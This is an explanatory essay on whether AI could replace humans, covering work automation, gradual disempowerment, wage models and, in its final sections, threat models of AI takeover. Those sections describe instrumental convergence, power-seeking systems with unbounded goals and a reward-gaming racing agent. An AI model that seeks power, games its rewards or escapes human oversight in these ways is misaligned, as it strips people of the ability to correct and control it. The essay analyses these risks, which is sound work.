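# Could AI eventually replace humans, and should that prospect deter its adoption?

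## What would it mean for AI to replace humans?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming, diagnosing illness or planning delivery routes. People were asking whether machines might replace humanity long before computers existed, and the question has become practical now that businesses and governments give more of their tasks to AI. Some think AI may eventually displace humans from work, from decisions or from existence altogether, and that this is a reason not to adopt it. Others support adoption because they think the danger is remote or manageable, think the benefits are too large to forgo, or trust researchers to keep AI doing what people want even as it changes.

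### Work, decisions and existence

"Replacement" can mean three different things. It can mean that AI takes over human work, such as writing code, translating, or reporting on X-rays. It can mean that AI takes over human decisions, such as whom a bank lends to or which drug a company tests next. Or it can mean that people die out and AI systems carry on without them. It is easy to mistake evidence that AI can take over work for evidence that humans will die out.

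Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is an example of AI replacing humans in some of their work, but not as decision-makers or as a species. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. AI is therefore doing much of the work that researchers would otherwise have done themselves or left undone. But Anthropic told METR that its researchers use the models mainly as assistants, and that fully autonomous contributions are not what drives the research. METR did see signs that such contributions will soon matter more, so this description of late 2026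 may not hold for long.

Whether the prospect of replacement should deter adoption also depends on the difference between adoption and development. Adoption means using AI in work, services and decisions, as when a hospital installs today's dictation software. Development means making more capable models. Someone who fears a future system too capable for anyone to stop has a reason to oppose training that system, but that fear alone gives them no reason to object to the hospital's software. If they fear instead that doctors will forget how to work without the software, a freeze on new models wouldn't help, because the existing software is enough to cause the problem.

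Adopting AI contributes to the development of stronger AI, since customers' fees help pay for the next model. The link is more direct at Anthropic, which uses its own models to speed up the development of new ones. Someone who opposes stronger AI can consistently object to that use without objecting to a hospital's use of AI.

### Alignment and control

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what the humans it serves want. Loss of control usually means that humans can no longer correct, stop or steer AI systems that matter to their future. Misalignment and loss of control can occur separately. If a system is badly aligned but people can still switch it off, it is a nuisance, and perhaps an expensive one. People can also lose control of a well aligned system, which may serve them well for years but leave them without a remedy if they change their minds or its aims shift.

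Most accounts of loss of control are about humans failing to constrain the AI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from the humans. To be in control, on their definition, is to be able to set plausibly attainable goals, ones that are not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. Their example is a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook: he has mastered his fields and still goes hungry. They think control takes four things:

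- the ability to set goals and to change them later;
- a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the literature calls "requisite variety";
- parts whose own goals fit the goals of the whole.

Any of these can fail without an AI gaining anything. Suppose a city runs its food distribution through an AI system, the system breaks down, and the people who once knew the routes and suppliers have retired. The city still wants to distribute food but no longer can, and no AI has benefited. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that humans can lose control through disruption alone, and that AI far below superhuman ability can cause this.

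This definition is so broad that, according to the paper that proposes it, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. The term is therefore less alarming than it sounds. The paper does specify that control comes in levels and always belongs to someone, so a shop can lose control of its stock while the town keeps control of its affairs. For decisions about adoption, the relevant loss is one at a high level that people cannot undo. It could happen through takeover, in which AI systems cause the loss of control by acting against human wishes, or through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many ordinary acts of adoption without any AI seizing power.

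### A worry older than computers

In June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, received a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist. He proposed that machines evolve much as animals do, with usefulness to humans in place of natural selection, and that people were building their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves. Humans would end up in the position of horses and dogs. Butler expected the machines to treat them well, because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and above all produce new ones. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) formally tests this conjecture. Butler thought the dependence would last only until machines could reproduce on their own, a prospect he called remote. He closed by demanding "war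 to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

It is hard to know how seriously he meant this scenario. In it, humans survive and have plenty of work, all of it tending machines, but they no longer make the decisions. Machines can evidently replace humans as decision-makers without also replacing them as workers or wiping them out.

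Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took up Butler's prediction a century later. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that people dismissed it because they assumed a machine can do only what its makers put into it. His counterexample was draughts programs that adjusted their play using records of past games and could beat the person who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of practice. His main concern was speed. Humans may be able to understand any machine eventually, but if it acts faster than they can follow, their criticism comes after the damage is done. He imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise output, where unsaleable stock may have bankrupted the owner by the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Where people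 cannot interfere in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is now called the alignment problem. He also saw that machines might become less obedient as they became more intelligent, because owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

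In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described the mechanism that makes people think replacement could come quickly. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine soon.

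By the late 1980s some researchers were ready to welcome successors to humans. According to a description of *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to equal humans within forty years, or by 2028. He argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, human culture can carry on without human biology. He described a future in which our "artificial progeny" have supplanted the human race, and he denied that this was oblivion. The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin were more torn, writing in *Artificial Life* (1991) that artificial organisms could turn out to be either the ugliest disaster on earth or humanity's most beautiful creation. They described how Butler's condition might cease to hold. At first humans redesign the machines for commercial purposes, and both benefit. Later the machines gain control over their own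 design and modify themselves. Farmer and Belin thought economic incentives made this unavoidable, and they worried particularly about self-reproducing weapons, which people might be unable to dismantle even if everyone agreed to. They also called it shallow to shun artificial life merely because it might succeed us.

None of this is evidence that AI will replace humans. Butler reasoned by analogy, and Good's intelligence explosion assumes that each improvement makes the next one feasible, which is an empirical question.

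### How far AI has got

The best-known measure of AI's ability to do human work is METR's "time horizon". METR gives models a large set of tasks, rates each task by how long people took to do it, and works out how long a task a model can handle at a given success rate, generally 50% or 80%. METR updated its time-horizon chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the doubling continued for a year, the length would grow about tenfold. Faisal's figures are second-hand, taken from The Information.

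They also concern tasks with answers that a computer can check. Developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and gets a reward for success. This works far better when success is easy to verify, so METR added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, and that models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Two kinds of task are a small sample of human judgment, but producing no useful designs is a poor result for systems that can do programming work that would take a person a week.

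Ramez Naam goes further and doubts that the chart is a good guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which AI manages much shorter tasks than METR's benchmark suggests. The length of real-world tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from the chart predict. His comparison leaves out most of Anthropic's experience because Anthropic has not released equally detailed data.

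METR's November report on Anthropic gives the nearest thing to an independent estimate of AI's part in AI research. It puts the company's research pace at double the old one, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with much uncertainty. Taken at face value, that means the company would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Infobae notes two large caveats. The underlying index measures easily verified tasks, so it may overstate real improvement, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to take METR's judgment on trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much more alarmed. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, Good's loop of machines improving machines, less than a year away.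 METR saw no evidence of major obstacles over the next twelve months, but said it had no confidence in that finding.

AI can already take over a lot of work whose results can be checked, but the case that it can take over decisions is much weaker. No one knows how long this gap will last.

### The two arguments

The concern about replacement runs like this:

1. AI can come to do what humans do.
2. When it does, humans lose influence over their own future.
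3. That loss is bad and hard to reverse.
4. Therefore the prospect should deter people from adopting AI.

Defenders of adoption have a reply at each step:

1. AI will not get that far, or will take so long that the prospect has no bearing on choices today.
2. Humans can hand over the work and keep their influence, because the systems stay aligned, or go on depending on people, or remain easy to shut down.
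3. The loss need not be bad if our successors are better than we are, and it need not be permanent.
4. Even if the premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The benefits may outweigh the risk, the danger may come from development and not adoption, restraint may achieve nothing while competitors press on, or research may solve the problem in time.

The argument depends heavily on premise 2. The evidence for premise 1 is mostly about AI replacing people at work, while premise 3 is persuasive because it concerns humans losing control over decisions or ceasing to exist. Anyone making the argument has to show how losing work would lead to either of those outcomes.

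The defenders need only one of their replies to succeed, but it must succeed fairly thoroughly. Suppose someone gives even odds to premise 1, even odds to premise 2 if premise 1 is true, and even odds to premise 3 if both are. The chance that all three hold is then one in eight. Few people would board a plane with a one-in-eight chance of crashing, so merely doubting the premises does not settle much. Some of the replies also weaken others. Anyone who says AI will never do what a good scientist does has to expect fewer cures and discoveries from it, and so has a weaker case for its benefits.

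The concern has its own gap between premise 3 and the conclusion. It also needs the claim that holding back adoption would make the loss less likely, and that the reduced risk would be worth what is given up. A hospital that stops using its dictation software immediately loses some of its doctors' time, and it is not obvious that this makes anyone safer.

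## Could ordinary adoption cost humans their influence?

If AI takes over people's work, it is not obvious that they lose anything besides their wages. They could still vote, own property and tell the machines what to do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that they would lose much more, even if every decision to adopt AI looked sensible and no AI malfunctioned. They make six claims:

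1. Economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want today, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these institutions in line partly on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the institutions cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over the labour and the thought, people's hold over the institutions weakens in both respects, and the institutions may drift away from what people want.
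4. Where institutions already reward things that harm people, AI will go after the rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, possibly not even enough to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues call that final state an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They think it is plausible but give no probability. In 2024, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher they quote, put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. He offered the figure as a personal belief and placed most of the risk between 2030 and 2040.

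### What keeps institutions in line

Kulveit and colleagues use "explicit alignment" for the influence people exert deliberately, through votes, strikes, boycotts and the choice of one shop over another. "Implicit alignment" is the influence people have merely because others need them. In the paper's example, anyone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and the customer can pay because somebody wants the customer's work too. Nobody in the chain has to care about the customer. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, so the economy depends on ordinary people both as consumers and as workers.

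Governments depend on people in much the same way. A government that wants tax revenue and a capable army has reason to build schools, even if its leaders do not care about anyone's welfare. A dictator needs police officers who will obey, and some may refuse to fire on a crowd.

Implicit alignment is a by-product of needing people, so no law protects it. A government that can raise money, fight and run its offices with machines does not need an educated population. Explicit alignment weakens too, because a strike hurts an employer only if the employer cannot replace the strikers.

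Kulveit and colleagues admit that it is hard to judge how much of institutions' good behaviour comes from implicit alignment, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. Pensioners seem at most a partial counterexample. Many democracies spend heavily on them even though they do little paid work, partly because they vote, but they live among workers who pay for the pensions and expect to draw one themselves. No democracy has had an electorate made up almost entirely of pensioners.

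### Why firms would hand over decisions

Firms have several reasons to adopt AI even if no one wants people to lose influence. A firm that has a person check every investment or order will be slower than a rival that lets the AI decide, and it may go under. AI is also easier to scale. A human expert needs years of training and cannot be copied, whereas a company can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing. Regulation also favors AI, because employers of humans have to deal with minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, while users of AI face few equivalents.

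The remaining reason is that people act on what they expect. If people think AI will soon translate contracts, fewer students train as legal translators and firms stop paying for the training. A few years later there are fewer human translators to hire, which strengthens the case for using AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and it can begin before AI can do the job well.

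Competition matters most to their argument because it applies to decisions as well as to work. The gaps in regulation look easiest to fix, because a legislature could tax AI labour the way it taxes wages.

People's loss of influence can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking share of the economy. They live on dividends, benefits or a basic income while AI systems make most of the decisions about what to produce. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms. AI-run businesses may outbid them for land and energy, and suppliers may stop making things for customers with so little money. Because AI would make cognitive work cheap, people might still have excellent entertainment even if they couldn't afford rent.

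Relative disempowerment is the more plausible of the two. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if nobody's living standards fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chooses. Others think a peaceful displacement might be acceptable.

### A government that lives on AI profits

An imaginary government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on company profits. Over twenty years, AI takes over most jobs. Taxes on wages then bring in $10 billion a year, and taxes on the profits of AI companies bring in $190 billion. The government's revenue has doubled, and it uses some of the money to pay every citizen an income.

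At the start, a training scheme that raised wages by 10% would have brought in another $8 billion a year in tax, so a finance minister would gladly have spent $5 billion a year on it. Twenty years later, the same scheme would bring in only $1 billion a year and lose money. A general strike would once have threatened the taxes on wages that made up 80% of government revenue, but those taxes now make up 5%. A few AI companies could now cause a fiscal crisis by moving abroad. Although nobody has acted unreasonably, citizens have little left to bargain with except their vote, and the government has more power over them because it pays their income.

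The closest real comparison is with rentier states, whose governments live on outside income such as oil revenue. Where people pay little tax, they tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. Norway is an exception, since it was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians also kept working and paying tax, so their government still needed them. Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions help, but it can't show that they would be enough if a government no longer needed its people.

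Besides providing revenue, citizens staff the army, the police and the courts, so a government that treats people too badly risks having its own forces turn on it. Automated weapons and surveillance would reduce that risk, and might let a government break up protests before they grew. If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, citizens may need AI to understand those laws. Governments have reasons to adopt these systems because rival states are adopting AI, machines may be cheaper than officials, and a machine under proper control doesn't take bribes or build up a faction.

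### Culture, and how one problem feeds another

The cultural part of the argument is the most speculative. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the texts became training data for later models. After a few lines of prompting, other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, would adopt a similar personality. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the harm was small. Humans also did much of the spreading, so Sydney is a weak precedent for a culture that doesn't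 depend on people.

Economies, states and cultures can correct one another, as when governments regulate firms or public opinion restrains governments, but firms can also use their wealth to influence governments and the public. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both policy and public attitudes. An AI company with far larger profits could lobby for loose rules on automation, which would add to its profits.

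Using one institution to repair another may also just move the problem from one to the other. A state that polices AI-made content to protect the culture gains power over what citizens believe. Giving citizens more direct power over the state also gives more power to anyone who can manipulate citizens.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described a similar decline six years earlier. He argued that machine learning is well suited to goals people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, and much less suited to what they want, such as preventing crime. Police forces would end up suppressing complaints, and companies would profit by manipulating customers. Because people really would be getting richer for a while, even well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". Another part of the post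 describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which is closer to takeover.

He presented all this as a danger if researchers fail to align AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that it could happen even if every system does what its user asks. For example, an AI system that serves a company perfectly will still help it replace its staff.

### What happens to wages

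Economists have worked out in more detail what happens when machines take over work. Much of their analysis concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a human can.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break work down into tiny tasks and rank them by complexity, for which they suggest using the amount of computing a machine needs to do the task. At any moment there is a threshold *I*. Machines can do every task below it, and only people can do the rest. If *k*(*i*) is the capital and *ℓ*(*i*) the labour that go into task *i*, the amount of the task that gets done is

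*y*(*i*) = *k*(*i*) + *ℓ*(*i*) if *i* < *I*, and *y*(*i*) = *ℓ*(*i*) otherwise.

The tasks complement one another, so more of one is of limited use without more of the others. The threshold rises exponentially over time.

At first automation raises wages, because machines turn out plenty of the simple tasks and production then waits on the people who do the hard ones. As the threshold rises, fewer tasks need people, until there are more workers than those tasks can absorb. The surplus workers have to compete with machines, and wages fall to what a machine would earn for the same work. This can happen while some tasks still need humans. Investment pushes the other way, because building more machines makes human labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios:

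| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over a constant fraction of tasks each period, and some always remain | Rise forever |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse |
| Burst of automation | AI quickly takes over many tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains | Collapse, then recover and grow |

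According to Korinek's later summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), wages in the 20-year scenario collapse before automation is complete. Output in the AGI scenarios grows about ten times faster than under business as usual, so society gets much richer while wages fall. The 5 and 20 years come from the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton guessed in May 2023. The simulations assume these dates to work out what would follow, so they are not evidence for them.

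Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks where an economy with AGI ends up. In the simplest version of his model, output is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the economy's total computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replicate all human work, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. A worker earns the value of the computing that her work saves and no more. The share of income that goes to labour is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). Since *Q* keeps growing and *H* does not, that share tends towards zero.

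It may have a long way to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain can perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and, from a 2023 source, that all the economy's computers together can perform about 10²¹. At the lower estimate, eight billion brains can perform nearly 10²⁶. If replicating people's work takes as much computing as their brains do, *H* was tens of thousands of times larger than *Q* at the time of that source. Restrepo suggests computers might reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run, which would leave human brains with a negligible share of the total.

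Even so, he finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Suppose 1% of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked in the old way, producing as much as such a group did before AGI. If they had been earning less than that in the AGI economy, their move would raise total output. But in an efficient economy no such move can raise output, so they must have been earning at least that much already.

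This proof relies on the zone not needing land or minerals that AI businesses also want, but Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose out in competition for such resources. Korinek and Suh find that scarce inputs can bring stagnation and a wage collapse. Restrepo answers that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined total of wages and returns to land would rise anyway, but that total could rise without helping people who own no land.

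He also compares against an economy with no computing power, while today's workers already benefit from computers. In *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They note that wages have fallen in the past when automation took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. They also expect a slow transition, citing a study of tasks that computer vision can already handle. It estimated that employing humans would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation got 50% cheaper every year.

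Who is right about wages matters less for human influence, because even Restrepo's optimistic result combines higher pay with a labour share of income near zero. That is almost exactly what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". Neither his model nor Korinek and Suh's includes an electorate, so we can use them to study how labour might stop mattering to production, but not how voters and politicians would respond. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies could turn their wealth into overwhelming political power, after which workers might not even receive the wages that Restrepo's model predicts.

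### Could people keep their influence anyway?

The theory of comparative advantage suggests that people will always have something to sell. A country can gain from trade with a partner that is better at everything, because the partner gains most by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest. Restrepo agrees that people would go on earning, since the computing that could replace them has other uses, but he doesn't think they would keep the important work. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while everything else grows. If AI produced ever more energy while people supplied a fixed amount of logistics, logistics would limit the growth of the whole economy, and automating it would be profitable too.

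His possible bottlenecks include energy, food, policing, national security and decision-making. Humans might keep work such as crafts, hospitality and live performance. Comparative advantage could therefore preserve people's jobs but leave them mainly with work the economy can do without.

People might instead keep their influence by owning the machines. Kulveit and colleagues doubt it, citing Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports only part of their case, because the aristocrats lost influence to other humans and did not generally end up destitute. Christiano raises a worry more specific to AI, that shareholders who try to use their profits to affect the world may be surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

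Redistribution would solve the problem of income, but it leads to the imaginary government that pays its citizens and no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues say that people who have lost their influence over the economy would come to depend on the state just as their influence over the state is weakening. They still include progressive taxes on AI revenue in their list of remedies, which is consistent because they regard most such measures as stopgaps. Restrepo suggests another form of redistribution, treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. If each citizen owned a share outright, a government that wanted the money back would have to expropriate property, as governments have done before, instead of simply trimming a benefit in the next budget.

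Korinek and Suh also consider a society that reserves certain jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, although machines could do them. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible. Keeping judges and lawmakers human also protects influence more directly than any payment could. However, lawmakers may come to rely on AI to suggest proposals, word them and even explain existing law, and a country with slow human officials may fall behind one that uses AI instead. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

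### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people hardly act in Kulveit and colleagues' account. The feedback in that account always makes matters worse, whereas real people form opinions about a technology, organise and fight over it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for rules on AI. The workers whom AI displaces are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also doubts that every country would go the same way. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States leaves much more to companies.

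This is a good objection to the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent, but a weaker one to the claim that it would happen at all. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and later workers won better terms from employers who still needed them. Employers with capable AI might not need workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that hold back from adopting AI to fall behind those that don't.

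Much therefore depends on whether people object while striking, voting and refusing orders can still make a difference. Some may not object. Jedlička himself imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", workers and investors who depend on AI for their livelihoods and would defend it against everyone else.

### What the evidence can show so far

Employment data so far give mixed evidence on whether AI is displacing workers. Ruan (2026) collects several studies in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. Albanesi and colleagues studied Europe before generative AI and found that exposure to AI was associated with employment growth, concentrated in highly skilled occupations. Bonfiglioli and colleagues compared US commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work, and found that AI adoption reduced employment. Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers adopted chatbots quickly, but that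 the effects on earnings and recorded hours were small in the first years.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. Exposure means AI could in principle do part of a job, while adoption means an employer has begun using it. The European study also covers an earlier technology. Ruan concludes that the effects depend on the task, the institutions, how firms adopt AI and the period studied.

Whether AI harms young workers in particular depends partly on how it affects people with little experience. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that generative AI raised productivity in customer support, especially among less experienced staff. Noy and Zhang found large gains in professional writing tasks, and the initially weaker writers gained most. Employers might hire more beginners because each is worth more, or fewer because each gets through more work. Both studies cover limited tasks over fairly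 short periods, so they cannot settle which will happen. Lay-offs are also hard to interpret. Jedlička notes that bad business decisions may be the real cause of job cuts that companies or the public attribute to AI, and that whom the public blames may matter more politically than the real cause.

None of these results shows whether people are losing political influence. A clerk may keep her job, hours and pay while software makes the decisions she used to make and she only confirms them. A town could lose half its jobs and still help elect a government that taxes AI heavily. To measure influence itself, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, the share of popular content that humans create, and the complexity of legislation. Some of this would be hard to measure, because a company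 could record all of its decisions as human even if a manager approved every AI recommendation within two seconds.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) look for disempowerment on a smaller scale, in how people use chatbots. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which builds on their work, they distinguish distortions of a user's picture of reality, value judgements and actions. Treating the AI as an authority, becoming attached to it or relying on it can amplify these distortions. Merely deferring to a chatbot does not count as disempowerment. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* also suggests that teaching people how AI works may make them less inclined to see it as an authority or a partner, but its author knows of no direct evidence for this.

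Sharma and colleagues connect these individual cases to what could happen to whole institutions. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. If those users win business because they are faster, but their work reflects values they would not have expressed on their own, economically and culturally important work would drift away from human values even though humans were involved in all of it. This is so far a hypothesis about competition, and records of individual conversations cannot confirm it.

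A gradual loss of human control could be especially hard to detect in the armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that it may happen in steps too subtle for anyone to notice before humans have ceded authority. The paper calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and suggests that researchers could then track military systems over time for early signs of it.

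## Could AI systems take control against human wishes?

People could lose their influence gradually even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked. In a takeover, AI systems act against human wishes and people fail to stop them. The usual argument that this could happen has five steps:

1. AI systems become better than humans at many tasks that matter, and people put them to work throughout the economy and the armed forces.
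2. Some of these systems pursue goals, and some of the goals are large and long-range.
3. The goals differ from what the developers intended.
4. Power helps with almost any goal, so the systems try to get it and keep it.
5. They are capable enough to succeed.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, illustrates the difference between narrow and broad goals with a stock-trading system. If its goal is to advise on one particular trade within the next minute, power is of little use to it. If its goal is to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means, more power is always useful. Developers might give a system such a broad goal deliberately, or the goal might emerge in training.

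AI systems can learn the wrong goal because developers reward what they can measure. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes an agent that developers trained to collect points in a racing game, expecting it to learn to win the race. Instead, it learned to go round in circles collecting points. This mistake was easy to see and could do no harm outside the game, but a subtler one in a more capable system would be harder to catch.

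The idea that power helps with almost any goal, known as instrumental convergence, goes back to Steve Omohundro. He argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources, protect themselves and resist changes to their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It takes resources from everything else, and because people would want to stop it, it has a reason to fight them too, even if it doesn't hate them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that whether a system gains by seeking power depends on its objective and its constraints. It therefore doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power.

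Adoption matters to this argument because people may hand over much of the control themselves. A system that already runs a country's power stations would need to gain less additional control to take over than one that suggests recipes.

### Would humans lose the power that AI gained?

Even if AI systems became very powerful, humans might not lose power as a result. Bales thinks it is easy to confuse two meanings of "power". "Power to" is the capacity to do a wide range of things, while "power over" is the capacity to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. If someone has illegitimate power over you, you have lost something by definition. But when a researcher discovers a cure for cancer, she gains wealth and influence, and her patients can also do more than before. Instrumental convergence concerns "power to", so further premises are needed to conclude that AI would disempower humans.

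Bales separates three things that humans might lose:

- In *domination*, AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people.
- In *incapacitation*, people can no longer build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter and friends.
- In *disenfranchisement*, humanity has no say in where civilisation goes.

AI systems might want power over people because human labour is useful to them or because humans might switch them off. Weak systems couldn't overpower anyone, and extremely strong ones would gain little from our labour and have little to fear from us. Bales calls the range of capability in between the "Goldilocks zone". If capabilities grow smoothly, AI should pass through it. But the zone may not exist, because any system able to overpower humanity might already be too strong to have much reason to do so.

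Even inside the zone, an AI system might do better by paying people than by forcing them. Countries often trade for things they could try to seize, because war is expensive and they might lose. Humans would probably retaliate against an AI that used force, using whatever AI systems they still controlled.

AI could also harm people even if it had no use for them and did not treat them as a threat. A system with an unbounded goal might take the land, energy and minerals that people need to live. This risk depends heavily on the goal, since a modest one would need few resources. Bales imagines AI systems that run the rest of the galaxy and leave Earth to us. Humanity would then have no say in most of what civilisation did, although daily life might be pleasant.

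Bales ends with ten claims that bear on whether AI would radically disempower humanity, including that some systems will have broad goals, that humans will give them substantial power, and that force will work better for them than cooperation. The claims don't all have to be true. He thinks the case for expecting disempowerment would be fairly strong if AI systems did become radically more capable than humans and pursued unbounded goals, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

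### How humanity might survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, put the burden of proof on the optimists. They reduce the threat to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive should be able to say which premise fails and how. They find four main possibilities and have a doubt about each:

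| Route to survival | What has to happen | Cappelen and colleagues' doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard for AI to become powerful enough | AI keeps improving, and a great deal of money and talent is going into it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into more powerful AI | The whole world would have to agree, although each country and company gains by carrying on |
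| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that stop them from destroying humanity | Resources are scarce and humans plan to control AI, so the goals are likely to conflict |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Ever more powerful systems need ever more reliable safeguards, and reliability has limits |

One success is enough. The chance of destruction is therefore

*P* = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × *f*₃ × *f*₄

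where each *f* is the chance that a route fails, given that the ones before it have failed. With invented odds of one half throughout, *P* is one in sixteen, or about 6%. To bring it down to one in a thousand, each route would have to succeed about 82% of the time even after all the previous ones had failed. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out a significant risk without being unreasonably confident about some route to survival.

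"Destroy" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and the loss of any meaningful choice about our own lives. If AI systems took political control but left people a good deal of private freedom, that would count as survival, although many people would call it a takeover.

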